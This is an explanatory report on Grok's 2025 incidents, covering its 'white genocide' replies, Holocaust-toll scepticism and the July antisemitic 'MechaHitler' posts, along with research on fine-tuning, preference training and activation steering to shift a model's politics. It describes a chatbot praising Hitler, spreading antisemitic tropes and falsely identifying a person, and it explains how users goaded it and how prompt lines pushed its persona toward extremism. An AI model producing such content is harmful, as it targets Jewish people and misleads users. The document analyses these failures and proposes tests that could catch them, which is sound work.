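| How often HBO had changed its name | Yes, first | "Skeptical of both narratives" | Nolan and Smith |
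| The pope's peace message in terms of the video game Fortnite | Yes, first | Courts call it a myth, but "the truth is murky" | Nolan and Smith |
| The location of a grassy landscape | Yes, but it could not identify the place | Distrust of "mainstream denials" is warranted | Axios |
| Whether a cat video was true | No | "Lacks credible evidence" | Peters |
| Whether a dog-show photo was true | No | "Highly controversial" | Cheddar |

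Two of the six replies disputed the claim, three hedged, and only the one about the landscape leaned toward it. The true proportions can't be estimated from six replies that reporters happened to preserve, especially as so many others are gone. But the six do show that the inserted text controlled the subject of Grok's replies much more reliably than the position they took on the claim.

Grok probably raised the white genocide claim and then cast doubt on it because its training conflicted with the new instruction. Its training data must have included a great deal of text that describes white genocide as a conspiracy theory, along with police figures and court rulings. If the instruction told Grok to treat the claim as real, the model had to combine that order with what it had learned, and possibly with other lines in the prompt about evidence. Guzdial similarly told 404 Media that it is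 not easy to make a language model spread one person's ideology quickly.

This explanation depends on wording that nobody outside xAI has confirmed. *Grok's Fixation on South Africa* quotes a version from Grok's output, in which the prompt instructed it to accept the claim as real and to reflect that view "even if the query is unrelated". If those words are genuine, the topic spread to unrelated replies because somebody explicitly ordered it, not because a condition was missing, and Grok followed the instruction about unrelated questions better than the instruction to accept the claim. But if the prompt only instructed Grok to discuss the controversy, the replies that expressed doubt did not go against it.

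Training does not always limit a prompt in this way. The July prompt was enough to reverse Grok's answer about political violence. But that question has defensible answers on both sides, so the model could change its answer without contradicting most of what it had learned. Its training would have given much less support to the claim of a white genocide.

The edit failed as an attempt at control. Its author may have wanted Grok to side with Musk about South Africa, but Grok often didn't, and the edit also spoiled answers on unrelated subjects.

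### The Holocaust death toll

On May 15, the day after the edit, Grok also cast doubt on the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust. *Musk's AI firm blames error for its Holocaust scepticism* (Kassam, 2025), published in the Guardian, reports that when asked for the number, Grok gave the established figure of six million but said it was "sceptical of these figures without primary evidence". It explained that "numbers can be manipulated for political narratives". Although Grok also called the scale of the tragedy undeniable, it was questioning a figure that abundant evidence supports. The US State Department's definition of Holocaust denial, which The Independent cites, includes grossly minimizing the number of victims.

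Most news reports attributed to xAI an explanation that seems to have come from Grok itself. The chatbot blamed a "programming error" on May 14 and wrote that an unauthorized change had caused it to question mainstream narratives. In another reply, quoted by Futurism, it defended its answer as "nuanced, not skeptical". *Grok’s Fixation on South Africa* reports that xAI itself blamed the earlier change, but according to The Decoder, the company had not clarified by May 19 whether the two incidents were connected.

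Grok's Holocaust reply may well have been connected to its "white genocide" replies. The Decoder suggests that the inserted text told Grok to doubt mainstream accounts in general, and that Grok applied this to the Holocaust, probably without anyone intending it. The evidence for that wording is again Grok's own description. The timing doesn't help much either, since Grok wrote that xAI had fixed the error by May 15, the same day as the Holocaust reply.

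A simpler possible explanation, which does not require a rogue edit, is that Grok was following its normal instructions. That month they included the warning not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media. That line had no condition attached either, so it also applied to facts as widely accepted as the death toll of the Holocaust. It can't have produced such doubts every time, because by May 21 Grok was answering questions about the Holocaust from mainstream academic sources. But if the line contributed, xAI's new review process would not have prevented the reply, since the company had approved the instruction.

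## Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025 and their causes

On July 8, 2025, less than two months after questioning the Holocaust death toll, Grok praised Adolf Hitler on X and called itself "MechaHitler", after a character in the video game Wolfenstein. xAI blamed old instructions that a code update had switched back on. The update probably explains most of what Grok posted that day, but Grok had posted antisemitic replies three days earlier, before the update.

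### From July 4 to July 15

xAI gave its times in Pacific time and most reporters used Eastern time. The table uses Eastern time throughout.

| Date in July 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Friday, July 4 | Musk announces that xAI has improved Grok "significantly" |
| Saturday, July 5 | Grok posts about Jewish executives in Hollywood |
| Sunday, July 6, 7:01 pm | xAI publishes the prompt line about "politically incorrect" claims |
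| Tuesday, July 8, about 2 am | A code update adds the old instructions |
| Tuesday, July 8, about 6:13 pm | xAI disables Grok on X |
| Tuesday, July 8, by 9:50 pm | xAI removes the "politically incorrect" line from the published prompt |
| Night of July 11 to 12 | xAI apologizes and explains the cause |
| Tuesday, July 15 | The "politically incorrect" line is back in use |

The Hollywood exchange began when a user remarked that films become almost impossible to enjoy "once you know". The Algemeiner's *Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot Promoted Antisemitic Conspiracy Trope After New Upgrade* reports that a second person asked "once I know what?" and Grok cited anti-white stereotypes and forced diversity. A user then asked whether a particular group runs Hollywood and injects these themes. Grok said yes and named Jewish executives. Fast Company's *Inside Elon Musk's Grok* (2025) dates the exchange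 to Saturday.

That same Saturday, Grok also wrote that Trump's and Musk's cuts to the weather services had contributed to deaths in the Texas floods, as *xAI updated Grok to be more ‘politically incorrect’* reports. Musk is unlikely to have wanted that answer. On Monday, Grok defended its comments about Hollywood, and some of its replies repeated claims about Jewish "cultural subversion", according to MobileSyrup (2025).

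Tuesday's posts were much worse. An X account under the name Cindy Steinberg, which Daily Dot describes as likely fake, had called the children who died in the floods "future fascists". Grok wrote that the person in a screenshot from a video was the account's owner, but NPR, in a report carried by Michigan Public, found that the video seemed to have been on TikTok since 2021. Grok then pointed to the surname and added "every damn time", a phrase from an antisemitic meme about Jewish names. When users asked what the phrase meant, Grok replied with a series of stereotypes about Jews.

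The exchange attracted far-right users, including Gab's founder Andrew Torba. Under one of Torba's posts, someone asked which 20th-century figure would best deal with "this problem", and Grok named Hitler. Czopek reports that when another user asked why, Grok described the methods of the Holocaust with approval. Grok repeated one neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times within an hour, according to members of Congress in their *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025).

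After xAI intervened, Grok answered only with images for a while, Peters reported that evening in *Grok stops posting text after flood of antisemitism and Hitler praise*. xAI deleted many of the posts. At about 6 pm, Grok's account wrongly blamed "an earlier model iteration", though xAI did not replace Grok 3 until the next day. The company also removed the "politically incorrect" line that evening, but it switched Grok off at around the same time, so the end of the posts doesn't show that removing the line stopped them.

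### Consequences

Turkey took the strongest legal action, although it objected to insults to politicians, not antisemitism. eWeek reports that Grok was accused of insulting President Erdoğan, his late mother and the country's founder, Atatürk. Prosecutors opened a criminal investigation, and a court ordered restrictions on Grok's content. PC Gamer's *Elon Musk claims Grok was manipulated into praising Hitler* calls the court order Turkey's first such ban on an AI tool. Poland planned to report xAI to the European Commission.

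Linda Yaccarino, the chief executive of X, resigned on July 9 but did not mention Grok as a reason. On July 21, sixteen members of Congress from both parties asked Musk what tests xAI had run before the update and whether those tests had shown any warning signs.

The posts did limited damage to xAI's business with the US government. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reports that one planned partnership fell apart because of them. But MediaPost noted that xAI announced contracts with the government, including the Defense Department, less than a week after the posts.

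### xAI's explanation

In its apology, xAI traced the problem to "a code path upstream" of the Grok account on X, apparently meaning software that prepares the model's input. An update to this software at about 11 pm Pacific time on July 7 began adding "deprecated", or retired, instructions to Grok's input, and they stayed active for 16 hours. xAI said the cause was independent of the underlying language model and that no other service built on Grok was affected. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the main parts of the apology.

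A web page called *Groks instructies* reproduces the full statement, including the retired instructions. Some were harmless rules of style, such as not including links. Others told Grok to mention any news or backstory related to a post, and to be "maximally based", internet slang for expressing one's views without caring who objects. xAI ran ablations, which are experiments that remove parts of a system to see which part causes a result, and blamed three lines. They told Grok:

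- to tell it like it is and not be afraid to offend "people who are politically correct";
- to understand the post's tone, context and language and reflect them in the response;
- to reply "just like a human" and keep the exchange engaging.

xAI said these lines led Grok to ignore its core values in order to be engaging, and to reinforce any leanings users had already expressed in a thread, including hate speech.

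Musk gave different explanations. On July 9 he blamed users, writing that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". On July 12 he complained that it was "surprisingly hard" to avoid both a "woke" Grok and MechaHitler. He wrote that he had spent hours trying to fix this with the system prompt, but too much "garbage" was coming in at the level of the foundation model (the underlying language model). Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025) quotes this post beside xAI's statement that the model was not the cause.

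The explanations are largely compatible. Users could have pushed Grok toward hateful replies, the retired instructions could have made this easier, and training must have supplied the material for those replies. xAI may have correctly identified what changed on the night of July 7, but that change was only one of the conditions that produced the posts.

xAI's word "deprecated" also leaves a question open. It implies that somebody at xAI had written these instructions for use and that Grok had once run on them. One of them, the warning about mainstream authority and media, was already in the prompt that xAI published in May, according to *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts*. xAI did not say when the three lines it blamed had last been active. If Grok had followed them for months without praising Hitler, something else must have changed by July.

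### How mirroring tone can produce an extremist

On X, the text that a model continues can include the thread above the user's question. If the last five posts are sneering and racist, a sixth in the same style is a likely continuation. Chatbots usually don't write it because their later training has given them a default persona (the consistent character that a model's answers imply), typically a polite assistant.

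The three lines xAI blamed all weaken this default. The instruction to reply like a human moves the model away from acting as an assistant and toward acting as an ordinary X user. The instruction to reflect the post's tone makes this user sound like the others in the thread. The line about giving offense makes the model less restrained and, like the phrase "politically incorrect", pushes it in a political direction. None of these lines mentions Jews or Hitler, and a developer who read them one at a time might have thought they were only meant to make Grok less dull.

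A chatbot can often copy a user's tone without harm. *@GROKSET* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026) includes an exchange in which a user swore at Grok while asking why a dead animal's feet twitched in boiling water. Grok swore too, but it gave a scientific explanation. It could copy the hostile tone without changing the facts about muscle proteins. Contempt for Jews, however, is both a tone and an opinion, so a model that copies the tone of an antisemitic thread will also express some of the opinion.

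The model can then take on the rest of the character. In its training text, people who write "every damn time" about Jewish surnames probably praise Hitler more often than others do. Once Grok had used the phrase, other things such a person might write became more likely. The user who asked for a historical figure to deal with "this problem" invited such an answer. Grok's answer became part of the thread, so its next reply had a more extreme conversation to match. Users were certainly asking for hateful answers by the end, but Grok could reach that point without anyone first asking it to play a Nazi.

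Research on other models supports parts of this explanation. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes a method of adjusting a model's internal activity to push it back toward its default assistant persona. In one example, researchers asked Llama 3.3 70B to play a resentful cyberbully and describe how it would take out its frustrations. The model wrote a threatening speech about fake accounts and public humiliation. When the researchers applied the method, without changing the model's weights, the model calmly described why some people post negative comments.

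Arguing with opponents can also make a persona more extreme. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025) reports that four models given political personas stuck more closely to their assigned ideology, and were more extreme, when they replied to counter-arguments. Because the researchers assigned these personas in advance, the experiment offers little evidence about how Grok acquired its persona.

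Migliarini and colleagues give the best evidence about Grok on X. They collected more than a million posts from threads involving Grok between March and early October 2025. A toxicity detector flagged 366 of Grok's replies, or 0.09%. Three people read all 366 and found that toxic replies mostly occurred when a user had asked Grok to play a character or when Grok had copied a user's hostile style. Most of the replies were only obscene or insulting, so copying a user's style usually doesn't seem to be enough to produce Nazi content.

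However, this collection probably missed most of the July 8 posts. The detector flagged no reply as an attack on an identity group, which would be strange if the sample had included many of them. In July the researchers sampled only about 150 conversations every six hours, or about 400 over the 16 hours in question. They also warn that X may have deleted the worst replies before they could collect them.

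### Comparing the explanations with the dates

The Hollywood replies of July 5 came more than two days before the code update, so the update cannot have caused them. xAI did not address these replies in its statement. They were milder than the posts about Hitler, and the user's question practically invited the answer, but they repeated the old conspiracy theory that Jews control the film industry.

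It is also unclear whether the "politically incorrect" line caused these posts. xAI published the line the following evening, but it copied its prompts to the public site by hand, so Grok may have received the line before it was published. One word in the reply is weak evidence for this, though Grok could have used it without having received the line. Grok wrote that critics "substantiate" the influence of Jewish executives, where "argue" would be normal, and the line published on Sunday allowed politically incorrect claims if they were "well substantiated".

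Musk's announcement on July 4 suggests another possible cause, an unpublished change to the prompt or the model. According to eWeek, Grok had called claims of "Jewish control" antisemitic in June and written that many factors shape media content. This suggests that something had changed by July 5, but a different question or chance could also explain why the two replies differ.

The published "politically incorrect" line was probably not enough by itself to cause Tuesday's posts. It had been public for about 31 hours before the code update. Grok repeated its claims about Hollywood during those hours, but the reported praise of Hitler came after the update. The line could still have contributed together with the retired instructions. If the posts required both, removing either one would have stopped them, and an experiment that removed only the retired instructions would have made them look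 like the whole cause.

The timing supports xAI's explanation best for the posts of July 8. The retired instructions became active overnight, the worst posts followed the same day, and they ended when xAI disabled the account. This does not prove the explanation, because disabling the account would have stopped the posts whatever the cause.

Musk's claim that users manipulated Grok is partly true. Neo-Nazi accounts goaded it into recommending a second Holocaust, according to Michigan Public. Users had also manipulated Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that praised Hitler within a day of its release on Twitter in 2016. But hostile users are on X every day, so their presence doesn't explain why Grok behaved so differently in July 2025. After Tay, the company should also have expected them.

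Some posts are hard to blame on a hostile user. Engadget's *Grok sure seems antisemitic after its recent update* reports that Grok used the number 88 "without context or prompting". Neo-Nazis use 88 as code for "Heil Hitler" because H is the eighth letter of the alphabet. Grok may have been picking up text from elsewhere on X, especially as the retired instructions required it to mention related news and its own behavior was news by then. But a reply that looks unprompted in a screenshot may have followed a post that the screenshot left out.

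Training must have played some part, since the model could not have reproduced neo-Nazi phrases it had never learned. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that the toxic output was unsurprising because developers first train such models on unfiltered online data. Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute pointed out that Grok had learned partly from posts on X. In June, Musk had asked X users for "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" statements to train Grok on. Many of the replies were false, including the claim that secondhand smoke isn't real. There is no evidence that xAI had used these replies by July.

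Training is a poor explanation for the sudden change on July 8. In Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*, the researcher Solomon Messing agrees that the data might have become more hateful as X reduced its moderation, but says this is hard to know without seeing it. A gradual change in the data also wouldn't explain a change in behavior after a single update. A new version of the model could, but xAI denied that the model was responsible. Most likely, training made the posts possible, and the retired instructions, perhaps along with the "politically incorrect" line, made them common.

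### What the return of the line shows

By July 15, xAI had restored a "politically incorrect" line, so it evidently did not consider the wording too dangerous to use. Reports differ on when the line returned and to which prompt. Field wrote on July 15, in *Grok will no longer call itself Hitler*, that xAI had put it back "in recent days". BusinessGhana's *xAI says it has fixed Grok 4's problematic responses* reported that the company seemed to have removed such wording from Grok 4's prompt. xAI keeps more than one prompt file, so the two reports may describe different files.

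At least one version of the restored instruction was also stricter. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reproduces a prompt that required "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims" for politically incorrect claims. The prompt also included a warning that X users were biased and an instruction not to engage directly with people who seemed to be trying to provoke or manipulate Grok.

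No outburst on the scale of July 8 is known from the weeks after the line returned. Grok 4 Heavy, xAI's $300-a-month version, did give its surname as Hitler that weekend, but xAI blamed the model's web searches. The line therefore doesn't reliably produce Nazi posts by itself. But the comparison is weak, because xAI had also replaced Grok 3 with Grok 4, deleted the retired instructions and announced a block on hate speech. The line may still have made the July 8 posts worse, even if it was harmless on July 15.

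The Decoder calls xAI's account "a flimsy excuse" and argues that Musk caused the whole controversy by trying to build his politics into Grok. This dismisses too readily a specific technical explanation that fits most of the dates. But the criticism has some force, because an accident can explain why retired instructions returned but not why xAI had written them. *No Grok No*, an essay posted the day after the outburst, calls a third, worse incident in one year "enemy action", meaning that it has happened too often to be chance. Poor testing would explain the repetition just as well, and nobody has produced evidence that anyone wanted Grok to praise Hitler.

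### What xAI's logs could settle

The journalist Max Read wrote that it was hard to be certain how one chatbot could have such a wild week (Read, in *Will the real MechaHitler please stand up?*). xAI could remove much of that uncertainty by releasing complete logs. For each reply, these would contain the model version and the full text the model received, including the system prompt, the thread and any search results. They would show whether the "politically incorrect" line was already active on Saturday, when Grok wrote the Hollywood reply, and whether its input included neo-Nazi material just before it wrote the posts containing "88".

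xAI also did not publish the results of its ablations. A useful test would give the same model the same hostile threads in four versions: with neither the retired instructions nor the "politically incorrect" line, with each one alone, and with both. If Grok praised Hitler only in the fourth version, the cause was the combination. Outsiders can run a rough imitation of this test, but only xAI has the original threads, including the posts it deleted, and the exact model.

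The records would also show what share of replies went wrong. The 100 repetitions in an hour suggest that the problem was widespread, but Grok answers a great many users, and the surviving screenshots give little indication of how many replies were normal.

### Tests that could have caught it

xAI said that it already tested Grok before each release, including with the range of "personas on X". Its statement does not make clear whether the July 7 update went through those tests. The change was to surrounding code, so a process that began only when someone changed the model or edited the main prompt could have missed it. The simplest safeguard is to record the complete text that reaches the model, after all the software has added its parts, and compare it with the text that the company approved. The retired instructions would have appeared immediately as extra lines.

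xAI could have tested for this behavior directly before the incident by replaying older hostile threads, as it did afterward when it simulated the threads that had triggered the posts. The tests would have needed several rounds of replies, since a single polite question would not reveal a persona that grows over a conversation. If Grok turned extremist in 1% of hostile threads, replaying 300 of them would give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). If xAI replayed ordinary threads instead, of which perhaps one in 100 is hostile, it would need about 30,000 for the same chance.

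Someone also has to recognize the output as extremist. A simple word filter would miss "Every damn time", which contains no slur, and 88, which looks like an ordinary number. JNS's *After posting support for Adolf Hitler, Musk takes Grok AI offline* carries a statement from the Anti-Defamation League, a Jewish civil rights organization, recommending that AI companies employ experts on extremist rhetoric and coded language. These experts would also know which threads to include in the test set.

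Finally, xAI could have released the update to a small share of replies first, with an automatic alarm for unusual repetition. Its staff noticed the bad replies on the morning of July 8, Pacific time, but did not disable Grok until 3:13 that afternoon, at least three hours later. The alarm could have switched the account back to the previous version when any one phrase suddenly appeared dozens of times an hour, regardless of its meaning.

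## Training a model toward a political position

Musk blamed Grok's foundation model in July 2025 after hours of work on the system prompt failed to fix the chatbot's politics. The alternative to rewriting the prompt is to change the model's weights. Researchers had shown two years earlier that this takes surprisingly little data and money, at least when the goal is only to move a model left or right.

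### LeftWingGPT and RightWingGPT

In *Danger in the Machine* (2023), David Rozado, a researcher at Otago Polytechnic in New Zealand, described RightWingGPT, a retrained model from the same family as the first ChatGPT. ChatGPT had scored left of center on 14 of 15 political questionnaires, and Rozado wanted to show how cheaply someone could build a model with the opposite leaning. He wanted it to favor traditional family values, low taxes, a strong military and patriotism, and to be somewhat willing to trade civil liberties for security.

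Rozado created RightWingGPT by fine-tuning the model on 354 right-leaning answers to questionnaire items and 224 longer answers, partly inspired by conservative thinkers such as Thomas Sowell and Milton Friedman. He used another model to reword the questions and produce more examples. The computing cost less than $300. RightWingGPT consistently preferred right-of-center answers on questionnaires outside its training data, so it had learned a general tendency rather than just a list of answers.

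A year later, Rozado trained three versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, including one meant to be moderate (*The Political Preferences of LLMs*, 2024). The table shows the main sources of training text and the amount of text in tokens (words or fragments of words). Each training set also included answers that GPT-3.5 Turbo had written on request.

| Model | Main sources | Passages | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
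| LeftWingGPT | *The Atlantic*, *The New Yorker*, books by Joseph Stiglitz and Bill McKibben | 34,434 | 7.6 million |
| RightWingGPT | *National Review*, *The American Conservative*, books by Sowell and Roger Scruton | 31,848 | 6.8 million |
| DepolarizingGPT | The Institute for Cultural Evolution, a think tank, and a book by Steve McIntosh | 14,293 | 17.1 million |

On a set of 11 questionnaires, LeftWingGPT moved left, RightWingGPT moved right and DepolarizingGPT ended up closer to the center. According to Rozado, DepolarizingGPT scored near the center because its answers were consistently moderate, whereas the base models in the same research did so because their left-wing and right-wing answers canceled out. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) also reports that when the partisan models wrote policy recommendations in their own words, most of these matched the intended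 side, as judged by another OpenAI model.

These experiments are good evidence that training can move a model in a chosen political direction, but they provide little evidence about how accurately it can reach a specific position, because Rozado aimed at regions of the political spectrum rather than particular scores.

### What fine-tuning does with the examples

Fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example answers. Suppose one example asks whether the minimum wage should rise and answers, "No, because it would cost unskilled workers their jobs." The training software calculates the probability the model gave each word of that answer, then adjusts the model's weights slightly to make those words more probable. After thousands of such examples, the model is more likely to answer "No" and argue that jobs would be lost. Its answers to other questions can change too, because the same weights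 produce all its answers.

This procedure has no setting for how far right the model should end up. The result depends on how one-sided the examples are, how many there are, how many times the model goes through them and how large each adjustment is.

Much of the effect of this training may be to make the model more willing to take a side at all. Wachter and colleagues trained left-wing and right-wing versions of GPT-3.5 and asked each for its view of 105 political statements, without requiring it to agree or disagree. The original model avoided taking a stance 92.55% of the time, compared with 0.42% for the left-wing version and 1.66% for the right-wing version. For a very small Llama model, the rate fell from 55% to 4% in the left-wing version and 13% in the right-wing version.

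Training a chatbot on one-sided answers may mostly teach it to stop giving both sides of an issue, a change that a forced-choice questionnaire would miss. This matters for a developer who wants the chatbot to be slightly more conservative but still give both sides.

### How preference training differs

Preference training adds a rejected answer to each example. In *PoliTune*, Agiza, Mostagir and Reda (2024) built such examples from posts on Truth Social, a network popular with conservatives, and from left-leaning forums on Reddit. A large Llama model filtered the posts, wrote a question to fit each one and wrote opposing answers. The researchers told the model to keep the rejected answer similar to the preferred one in length and in the points it covered, so that the two would differ mainly in their politics.

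They used direct preference optimization, which compares the model in training with a frozen copy of the original. For each pair, it calculates a margin:

margin = β × [log(new ÷ old probability of the preferred answer) − log(new ÷ old probability of the rejected answer)]

Training adjusts the weights to increase this margin, and pushes less hard as the margin grows. If the preferred answer has become twice as probable and the rejected one half as probable, the part in brackets is log 2 + log 2, or about 1.39. Agiza and colleagues set β to 0.1, which makes the margin 0.14. A low β lets the model move far from the original before the push weakens, so β affects how much the model changes but doesn't specify a position on a political scale.

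About 2,800 right-leaning examples or 2,300 left-leaning ones were enough to move Llama 3 8B to the intended side. The researchers needed only one graphics processor because they trained a small set of added weights and left the original weights unchanged. Ordinary fine-tuning on 9,000 to 11,000 social media posts had also moved the models, but the answers were often sloppy. For example, a version of Mistral 7B meant to lean left described itself as "a libertarian".

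Even the better-written answers did not always take the expected position. In one set of examples, a Llama model wrote that the death penalty is racially unjust, so it was presumably the left-leaning version. But it also strongly agreed that controlling inflation matters more than controlling unemployment, a view more common on the right, and justified this with the hope of "a more equitable economy for everyone". The model seems to have learned left-wing wording better than left-wing positions on economics.

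The choice of training pairs can also change which sources a model favors, perhaps on every subject, as well as its opinions. In one right-leaning pair, the question was how the model checks its sources. The preferred answer named the Heritage Foundation, Fox News and Breitbart, and the rejected one named the BBC and the *New York Times*.

### Aiming at five positions

Left and right are large targets. Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2025), in *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models*, tried to hit five smaller ones: progressive-left, left-wing, center, right-wing and conservative-right. The researchers, at the University of Cyprus, first sorted US politicians into these groups by whose bills they co-sponsored. They then built four training tasks:

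- answering political questions as politicians in the group had done;
- filling in missing words in party manifestos, with centrist sentences written by GPT-4o;
- ranking five statements on one issue from most to least agreeable;
- identifying the subjects of bills in Congress.

The researchers trained three small models, Phi-2, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, in two stages. The first stage gave each model a broad left, center or right lean, and the second refined the left and right versions into narrower positions. For comparison, the researchers told the original models in the prompt which ideology to adopt.

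On questionnaires, fine-tuning separated the positions much better than prompting did. On a test scored from -100 to 100, the gap between the progressive-left and conservative-right models was 4.2 points with prompts alone and 28.5 after fine-tuning. On the Political Compass, the gap between the progressive-left and center models grew from 2.4 points to 7.4. Adding the prompt to a fine-tuned model made little difference.

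This comparison probably understates what prompts can do, because the untrained models were base models, which follow instructions poorly. In Bernardelle and colleagues' experiments with finished models, a two-word label moved the larger ones by about five points on the Compass's economic scale.

Fine-tuning also did not reliably separate neighboring positions. On the Compass's economic scale, the right-wing and conservative-right models were 1.9 points apart and the two left models were 1.0 point apart, and both gaps could be due to chance.

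In the most direct test of accuracy, the researchers asked the models whether they would co-sponsor each of 1,000 bills. They turned the answers into scores from 0 (left) to 1 (right) and compared these with the scores of members of Congress. The table gives the scores for four of the positions, with the models in the order Phi-2, Mistral, Llama 3.

| Intended position | Average real member | Prompt only | Fine-tuned |
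|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive-left | 0.11 | 0.15, 0.12, 0.11 | 0.24, 0.23, 0.26 |
| Left-wing | 0.25 | 0.25, 0.20, 0.22 | 0.36, 0.34, 0.28 |
| Center | 0.45 | 0.46, 0.43, 0.38 | 0.47, 0.50, 0.46 |
| Right-wing | 0.69 | 0.74, 0.75, 0.79 | 0.78, 0.72, 0.63 |

All three models fine-tuned to be progressive-left ended up close to the average left-wing member, one position away from their target. The prompted models were closer to the target in most cases.

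Paschalides and colleagues reached a different conclusion, marking 13 of the 15 fine-tuned models as matching real members, against 8 of the 15 prompted ones. But their stated rule is that a model matches if it falls within one standard deviation of the real average, and by the deviations they report, only 7 of 15 pass in each group. Those deviations also don't fit the averages in the table. With the averages, 11 of the 12 prompted scores above pass and only 6 of the 12 fine-tuned ones do. The figures can't all be right, so this test doesn't establish that fine-tuning hits a chosen position better than prompting, although the questionnaires do show that it pushes the extremes further apart.

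### Steering the model while it runs

A developer can also shift a lean without retraining, by changing the model's activations, the temporary numbers it calculates while processing text. Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, measured the lean of seven models in 14 languages, then tried to steer one of them, Llama 3.1 8B, in five languages. The method has four steps:

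1. Run the model on 1,280 liberal and 1,280 conservative texts, and record the activations of its 1,024 attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier words to later ones.
2. Train a simple classifier on each head to tell the two kinds of text apart. The best one was right 90% of the time. Keep the 256 heads with the best classifiers.
3. For each of these heads, average the activations for each side and subtract one average from the other. The result, scaled to a standard length, is a direction, v, that points from conservative to liberal or the reverse.
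4. While the model answers a question, add α × σ × v to the head's output. Here σ is how much the head's activations normally vary along that direction, and α is the strength that the developer chooses.

In English, this moved the model's Political Compass results toward the intended side for all 11 wordings of the request. Directions calculated from English texts also worked in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French.

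In principle, a developer can change α, the steering strength, in seconds and test again, which isn't possible with fine-tuning. But Gurgurov and colleagues tried only three strengths (20, 25 and 30) and did not try to hit a target score. In some languages, steering also left too few usable answers for the score to mean much. In English, the model gave at most 1.4 unusable answers on average to the test's 62 propositions. But steering it left in Turkish at a strength of 25 raised unusable answers from 0.6 to 32.8, more than half the test, and steering it right in Romanian at 30 raised them from 2.9 to 37.1.

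The same kind of steering can also give strange results in free text. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to find a partisan direction in the same model, then steered the model along it as it completed 150 political sentences. The model completed "Medicare for All would" with praise for its fairness when steered left and with "a nightmare for taxpayers" when steered right. Even at the weakest setting, the right-wing version attributed a quotation to a real Republican congressman, and Tam could find no record of him saying it.

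Some completions contradicted the intended leaning. When pushed to the left, the model generated a warning, attributed to Barack Obama, that packing the Supreme Court was a "grave threat" to democracy. When pushed to the right, it generated text that called court-packing "a power grab by Trump" but then defended a law adding justices as constitutional. Removing the partisan direction altogether did not reliably produce neutral text, and the sentence about Medicare for All was still conservative. Tam suggests that partisanship may occupy several directions or reappear in later stages of the calculation. Either would make it hard to set an exact political position by adjusting a single direction.

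### What Meta and xAI have disclosed

In *The Llama 4 herd* (April 2025), Meta announced that it had reduced the political lean of its Llama models. It said that all leading models lean left because of the training data available on the internet. Meta reported that Llama 4 refused fewer than 2% of questions on debated topics, down from 7% for Llama 3.3, and that its refusals were unequal between sides less than 1% of the time. It also reported that Llama 4 gave answers with a strong political lean half as often as Llama 3.3, and called Llama 4's rate "comparable to Grok".

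Halving the rate of strong leans is a large change, but Meta did not publish the rate, the questions or its definition of a strong lean, so outsiders can't tell how much Llama 4 still leans. A model that used to decline a question about abortion and now argues for one side has a lower refusal rate but a stronger lean, so the drop in refusals is not on its own evidence of balance. Jesse Dodge of the Allen Institute for AI questioned why Meta would advertise fewer refusals at all, according to Axios' *Meta's move on AI bias raises risk, eyebrows* (2025). Later that year, Llama 4 Maverick came last of six models in Anthropic's paired-prompt test, far behind Grok 4.

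Meta described in general terms how it trained the model after pretraining. It fine-tuned the model lightly, then used reinforcement learning, which has the model try answers and rewards the better ones, and finished with light preference training. It also dropped more than half of its fine-tuning examples because they were too easy. But Meta presents these steps as ways to improve reasoning and conversation, and does not connect any of them to politics. Gizmodo's *Meta Says Its Latest AI Model Is Less Woke* notes that the company did not disclose its training data. Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* gave Meta a score of zero on whether it names its largest public datasets.

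In June 2025 Musk announced a more ambitious plan for Grok, writing on X that xAI would use its next model to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge", adding missing information and deleting errors, and then retrain on the result. He did not explain how the model would recognize an error. This is a serious gap because a model with a political lean may carry it into the text it rewrites, and Musk had complained that Grok's existing training gave it the wrong lean.

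His request that month for "politically incorrect" facts would have given a one-sided picture even if every reply had been true, because it selected facts by whom they offend. Training on such a collection could still shift a model's politics, since Rozado had done so with 578 answers and some rewording. It is unclear how much of either plan xAI carried out.

In early 2026, Musk promoted a test version of Grok 4.20 as "BASED" and as the only AI that doesn't equivocate when asked whether America is on stolen land. Fox News reported that in the screenshots he posted, Grok answered "No", ChatGPT and Claude eventually answered yes, and Gemini called the matter complex. Grok also answered "yes" when asked whether Trump was right to authorize a strike on Iran, while ChatGPT answered "no". If the standard is giving both sides, these one-word answers are all equally slanted.

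Grok 4.20 reportedly gave the opposite answer about stolen land when the question was worded differently. If so, xAI had changed the model's reply to a particular wording more than its political position. An xAI spokesperson told Fox News that the model was "engineered to pursue maximum truth" but did not describe any training data or method. The screenshots don't show that xAI retrained the model to change its politics, because a new system prompt could produce the same replies.

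### Direction and amount

A developer who trains a model to move left or right can expect to succeed. Several research groups have done this in both directions with modest resources, although mostly on models that are now old or small.

There is much less evidence that a developer can choose how far the model shifts. The obvious approach is to save copies during training, test each one and keep the copy closest to the target. Agiza and colleagues scored their models repeatedly during training, but they did this to observe the shift and did not try to stop it at a chosen point. Their main scoring also relied on only four questions, about the Republican Party, Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and the model's own ideology. A model could reach the target score on those questions and still be well to the left or right of the target on taxes.

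## How training on one subject shifts answers on others

Training a chatbot to take a political side on one subject usually changes its answers on other subjects too. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, trained GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, only on economics. Its answers on criminal justice, health and the environment then moved toward the same political side. The researchers call this spillover ideological generalisation. In their main experiment, it was not much smaller than the change in the model's answers on economics.

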